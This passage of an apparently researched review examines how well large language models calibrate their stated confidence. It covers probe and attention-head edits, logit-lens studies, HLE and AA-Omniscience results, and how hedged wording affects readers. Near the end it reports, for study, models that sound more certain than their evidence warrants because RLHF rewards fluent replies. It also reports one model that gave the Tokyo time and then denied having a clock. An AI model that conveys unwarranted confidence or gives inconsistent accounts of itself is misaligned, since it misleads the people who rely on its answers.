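Qwen's original ECE roughly implies that 78 of every 100 confident answers are right. If so, the edit at the last token leaves about 70 right answers and 4 wrong ones marked "yes", so about 95% of the answers marked "yes" are right. But the edit also marks about eight right answers "no", which loses some warranted confidence.

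The results were weaker on Gemma, whose activations separated confident errors from confident right answers less clearly. Li and colleagues tested only mathematics, with a yes-or-no rating, and trained the probe on problems from the same collection. As with the two-stage method, the probe distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and the edit makes the model's stated confidence match the probe's output.

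A fixed edit can also affect some answers more than others, because an attention head's contribution depends on the input. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) use fewer than 50 examples to find heads that support confident errors and heads that do not help confident right answers. They switch off a few of these heads for every question, and report that this improves the calibration of answer probabilities on five multiple-choice tests while maintaining accuracy. The method needs no probe when the model is in use, but it cannot make an exception for an answer whose confidence was justified.

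### What calibration training changes across layers

If a model already has the information it needs, training it to state better confidences should change little besides the final step. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's layers before and after such training, using a reward algebraically the same as RLCR's. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly to 35.8%. Stating 35.8% confidence for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had learned more than to lower its average confidence.

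Guo and colleagues compared the model's activations at the confidence number before and after training. The similarity was near 1 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means the same geometry. Training changed the model's token probabilities mainly at the number itself, and hardly at all during the reasoning.

They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which token that layer favours. Before training, the model ended up strongly favouring high numbers for both right and wrong answers. After training, its late layers shifted toward low numbers for many of the wrong answers.

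In a second kind of training, Guo and colleagues taught the model to insert a marker for uncertainty while it was still reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. If the marker does not affect the answer, using it gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%. Unlike the first kind of training, this one progressively changed the geometry of the late layers, even though the weights in the two trained models had moved by similar amounts and in similar places.

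The contrast fits the idea that training stated confidence connects existing information to the output, whereas the marker requires something new. It doesn't prove this, because the similarity measure mostly reflects the directions along which activations vary most. A change along a direction with little variation could affect confidence a lot while barely changing the similarity score.

### Confident errors without an early warning

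Huang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about post-trained models. They applied the logit lens to confident answers to short factual questions and found that right and wrong answers developed the same way. In Mistral-7B, the gap between the two leading tokens stayed near zero through the first 26 of 32 layers, then grew past 4 points within about three layers. They conclude that there is no early internal sign of a confident error.

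They also checked whether the correct name was present but suppressed at the last moment. In confident errors, the correct token ranked first only about 4% of the time and below fiftieth more than a third of the time. Linear probes did not find the correct name in the intermediate activations either.

These results and those of Miao and Ungar mostly measure different things. The logit lens shows which token a layer favours, while a probe can use any direction in the activations, including directions that have little effect on the next token. If accuracy has its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the one that controls stated confidence, there is no reason to expect the logit lens to show it. The missing correct name shows that the model could not have given the right answer, but its activations could still have contained a sign that its answer was doubtful.

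The selection of answers also differs. Huang and colleagues compared only answers that ended with a confidence of at least 0.95, so right and wrong answers had similar output confidence by design. The correlation of 0.80 covers questions on which the model's accuracy varied widely, and any measure looks better when questions range from easy to hard. The correlation would probably be much lower among answers that were all near-certain.

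Some of the disagreement may be real. The clearest test would be to train a correctness probe on confident factual answers alone. Li and colleagues did something similar with mathematics and found a strong signal, but a written solution can contain visible mistakes, unlike an invented birthplace. Probes have been weaker on factual questions. Kumaran's reached 0.66, and Roy and colleagues' probes did worse than answer probability in all but the smallest models.

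Post-training can also make one measure of confidence uninformative. Huang and colleagues measured semantic entropy, which is high when repeated samples give answers with many different meanings. Its AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51, about chance, for post-trained ones. A developer would then need another measure of confidence, such as answer probability or a probe. The evidence that the fault lies only in how models report their confidence is fairly good for mathematics but much weaker for obscure facts.

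### How well truth probes are calibrated on new data

Methods that use a probe to correct a model's stated confidence depend on the probe's calibration. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four types of probe on simple true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements, then tested them on other material.

The first test applied probes trained on affirmative statements to negated versions of the same facts. With Llama 2 7B, the probes failed on all six topics. With Llama 3.1 8B, they did better than chance on four, and with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, on all six. Better than chance is a low bar, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. In a weaker model, a "truth direction" may partly reflect the wording of the training statements.

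Probes trained on simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B also worked on MMLU and TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question, and 55% of the answers were right. The best probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were right. This implies that about 20% of the rejected answers were right, so the probe partly separated right answers from wrong ones. But it accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers.

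Calibration carried over less reliably than the ability to rank answers. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally helped the probes tell true from false, but consistently improved calibration only for one type of probe on TriviaQA. On two reading tasks and one summarization task, some probes became more accurate but worse calibrated, which Bao and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

Their tests also avoid a common cause of miscalibration, which is a difference between the share of true answers in training and in testing. Most of the test sets paired each true answer with a false one, and TriviaQA was close to an even split. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of true and false statements gives an answer a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. On a set where only 20% of the model's answers are true, the starting odds are 1 to 4. If the probe's evidence is equally strong there,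 the correct odds are 4 × 1/4 = 1, a probability of 0.5. The probe would still rank the answers just as well, but its estimate of 0.8 would be 30 percentage points too high.

A developer can correct this shift using answers from the new setting that have been marked right or wrong, as Miao and Ungar do when they recalibrate their probe on separate questions from the same source. They show that their steering vectors transfer from mathematics to other subjects, but do not report whether the accuracy probe does. But users of a general-purpose assistant ask about many subjects with very different error rates, and seldom mark the answers.

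## Calibration of released models and how readers take their answers

Most people use models from developers who do not describe the training in any detail. Outsiders can test such a model's answers and stated confidence, but they can't compare it with its base model or change one part of its training. Their tests can therefore show that a released model is overconfident, but not which training method caused this. Developers rarely publish calibration results, so most of the evidence comes from public benchmarks.

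### Confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions with short, checkable answers, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. About 41% of the questions are mathematics, and 24% are multiple-choice. The model is prompted to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then extracts the answer and marks it right or wrong.

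The benchmark reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. Using the same groups as Murphy's decomposition, where a share w of the answers has average confidence c and hit rate h, the error is

√(Σ w(c − h)²),

which is the square root of the reliability term. Large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. If half the answers have no gap and the other half have a gap of 40 points, ECE is 20% and the RMS error is 28%.

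How the organizers chose the questions makes models look overconfident. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models failed it, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. If the organizers keep only the 20 it got wrong, its accuracy on the test is zero and its calibration error is 80%, although it was perfectly calibrated on the full set. The effect should be weaker for later models, which weren't used in the filtering, but they probably share some of the earlier models' mistakes.

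Errors in the answer key can also make models look overconfident, because confident right answers are marked wrong. The Center for AI Safety maintains a corrected version, HLE-Rolling, partly because the best models may soon reach the highest score that such errors allow on the original.

### From o1 to o3

Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini*, compared four of OpenAI's reasoning models for Scale AI. They also calculated the error each model would have if a random number from 0 to 100 replaced its stated confidence.

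| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | RMS error | RMS error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |

Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 85 points for o1 and 35 points for o3. Of that 50-point reduction, 38 points came from lower confidence and 12 from higher accuracy.

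Readers could have inferred from o3's lower confidence that many of its answers were doubtful, but it gave little help in deciding which ones to check. Its confidence values were spread almost evenly from 0 to 100, its accuracy hardly rose with them, and its calibration error was not significantly better than the random baseline.

The published errors are probably a few points too low. An RMS error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, yet for three of the four models the published error is about two or three points smaller than that gap. The random baselines also look low. Confidences drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 should have an error of √((0.5 − a)² + 1/12) at accuracy a, which gives 41% for o3 rather than the published 36%. Both discrepancies would arise if the calculation left out a small share of the most confident answers. The discrepancies are too small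 to explain the difference between o1 and o3.

Han and colleagues also used the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K to test whether o3 was less confident about everything. It solved 96.7% of them with an average confidence of 84%, and its calibration error was 24%. The older o1 gave a confidence of 100% on nearly every problem and had an error of only 4%, because the calibration error of a model that is always certain equals its share of wrong answers. o3's lower confidence therefore made its calibration worse on easy questions. Its average confidence was still 29 points higher on GSM8K than on HLE, so its confidence did reflect the difference in difficulty between the two sets.

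When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence as well as state it, o3's calibration error on GSM8K fell from 24% to 9%. o3 did not give the explanation, but the added request eliminated most of its confidence ratings below 50%. A released model's calibration score therefore depends partly on the prompt.

### Later models on the same test

Accuracy on HLE has risen a great deal since o3, but calibration has improved much less consistently. The table combines results from the benchmark's paper with the first three entries on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in autumn 2026. The last column shows the calibration error a model with the same accuracy would have if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

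| Model or board position | Accuracy | RMS error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 92% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| First on the board | 54.8% | 39% | 45% |
| Second | 46.5% | 20% | 54% |
| Third | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |

The second and third entries are almost equally accurate, so accuracy cannot explain why the second has a calibration error of 20% and the third 51%. If these errors come mostly from overconfidence, the second model's average confidence was about 66% and the third's was about 97%, which is close to being certain of every answer.

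The progress at the top of the board came from higher accuracy. In August 2025, the top entry on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* board had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50%, the same figures as GPT-5 in the paper. The leader in autumn 2026 was 29.5 points more accurate. If confidence had stayed the same, the error would have fallen by 29.5 points, but it fell by only 11. On the same assumption about overconfidence, average confidence rose from about 75% to about 94%, which cancelled most of the benefit.

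The calibration of OpenAI's own models did not improve steadily either. GPT-5 was more accurate than o3 but had a larger calibration error. Of the 53 entries with a listed calibration error on the autumn 2026 leaderboard, only one had a lower error than o3.

We don't know how the developers trained these models, so we can't say whether a reward for correct answers raised their confidence. Developers of models released after the benchmark also had access to its public questions, and if a model has seen some of the answers, higher confidence may be justified on this test than on new questions. The second entry on the board has both high accuracy and moderate confidence, so the two can go together.

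### How often models guess

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures what models do when they don't know a fact. It has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software, and the models answer without tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

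The denominator counts every question the model did not get right. A rate of 50% therefore means the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not that half of its answers were wrong.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* added rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

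The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with the hallucination rate, it shows roughly what happened on every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Right, among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |

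Opus would mislead someone who believes every answer much more often than either Gemini model would, but it would also teach them more facts. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds 50%.

Results from the benchmark's previous version suggest how good the extra guesses were. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 50% and 15% for Argon. On every 100 questions, Astra therefore gave about 13 more right answers and 11 more wrong ones, and the net scores were almost equal, at 43 and 42. If the two models knew the same facts, Astra's additional answers were right slightly more than half the time. Guessing with that accuracy is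 reasonable under a one-point penalty for wrong answers, but readers need to know that these answers are guesses.

### Why the hallucination rate is not a calibration score

The benchmark does not record how sure the model was, so two models with very different calibration could get the same rate. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with 100% confidence and gets the other 40 wrong, saying each time that it is almost certainly mistaken. Its hallucination rate is 100%, although its stated confidence is nearly perfectly calibrated. A second model also gets 60 right, declines 36 and gives four wrong answers with complete certainty. Its rate is 10%, but readers would get no warning that those four answers might be wrong.

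A model doesn't need much knowledge to get a low rate either, since one that declined every question would score 0%. Before Google released Gemini 4, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The rate can even rise when a model learns something. A model that gets 60 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10/40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 10/20, or 50%. So when two models differ in accuracy, part of the difference in their rates comes from the more accurate model's smaller denominator. This explains only a little of the difference between the two Gemini models. If Carbon had given as few wrong answers as Argon, its rate would have been about 5% instead of 11%.

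Developers now have more reason to watch this number, because accuracy on these questions makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis' overall index and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The best net scores have risen. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the benchmark launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the leader scored 13. Carbon scored 54 in October 2026, after Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

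### What wording does to readers

A user who asks an ordinary question rarely sees a confidence percentage and must judge the answer from its wording. Developers have published norms that address this. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, its models should convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. But HLE scores a confidence number that the tester requests, and AA-Omniscience scores whether the model answers, so neither checks whether the wording of a normal reply meets that norm.

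Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite several experiments on how readers respond to models' answers. In one, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with replies from a fictional AI search engine. When the replies contained a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. The improvement seemed to come from people relying less on wrong replies, although they still accepted some.

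Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with explanations that varied in length and wording, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations increased their trust even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

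Length can change both an answer's probability and, as these results show, how much readers trust it. A truthfulness intervention that makes a model give longer explanations could therefore increase misplaced trust without changing any calibration score.

Hedging can also lead readers to waste time checking correct answers that sound hesitant. If a model hedges every reply, readers can't use the hedges to decide which answers to check.

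### The argument of *The Polite Liar*

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that a well-calibrated model can still mislead its readers. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but it phrases every answer as "The answer is X". Readers never see the 70% probability, and a reader who trusts the flat wording will be wrong 15 times.

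A model asked what caused the Bronze Age collapse might give a 40% probability to invasions by the Sea Peoples, 30% to climate change, 20% to a breakdown of economic and political systems, and 10% to other explanations. If it replies only that the Sea Peoples caused the collapse, a student gets no hint that historians disagree.

DeVilling blames RLHF, arguing that raters prefer fluent, complete replies to hedged ones, so training rewards a model for sounding reliable whether or not it has grounds for what it says. DeVilling calls such replies "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to hide it. In one example, a commercial model gave the exact time in Tokyo, then said when challenged that it had no access to a clock.

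The examples show that a model can have good calibration numbers and still write misleading prose, but not how often this happens, since the paper is conceptual and contains no new measurements. Its account of RLHF has some experimental support from Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models scored the same response higher when it carried a higher confidence rating. But DeVilling also describes the resulting models as well calibrated internally and overconfident only in what they write. The comparisons of base and post-trained models contradict this for many open models, whose answer probabilities also became overconfident.

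DeVilling concludes that the remedy is training in "communicative humility" rather than a better calibration metric, but the trivia example does not require choosing between them. If readers take "The answer is X" to mean 95% confidence and the model is right 70% of the time, its wording has an ordinary calibration error of 25 points. Measuring only the hidden probability would miss this error. A tester could instead ask readers how likely they think each answer is to be right, much as Steyvers and colleagues did, and calculate a Brier score from their replies.

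DeVilling proposes dividing the average assertiveness of a model's replies by the average strength of the evidence behind them. A ratio near 1 would mean the two match. DeVilling offers the ratio as a guiding principle, since nobody yet has a good way to measure the evidence behind a reply. The ratio would also miss some failures because it compares averages. If a model is far too assertive on half its answers and too timid by the same amount on the other half, the ratio is still 1.

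The paper also recommends matching phrases to confidence, with plain assertions above 90%, qualified ones from 60% to 80%, and an open admission of doubt below 60%. That would help only if the model's confidence is well calibrated and readers understand the phrases as intended. "It might rain" can suggest a 20% chance to one person and 60% to another. A percentage avoids that ambiguity, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument that even an accurate number may mislead if the model expresses it in a way people find unnatural.
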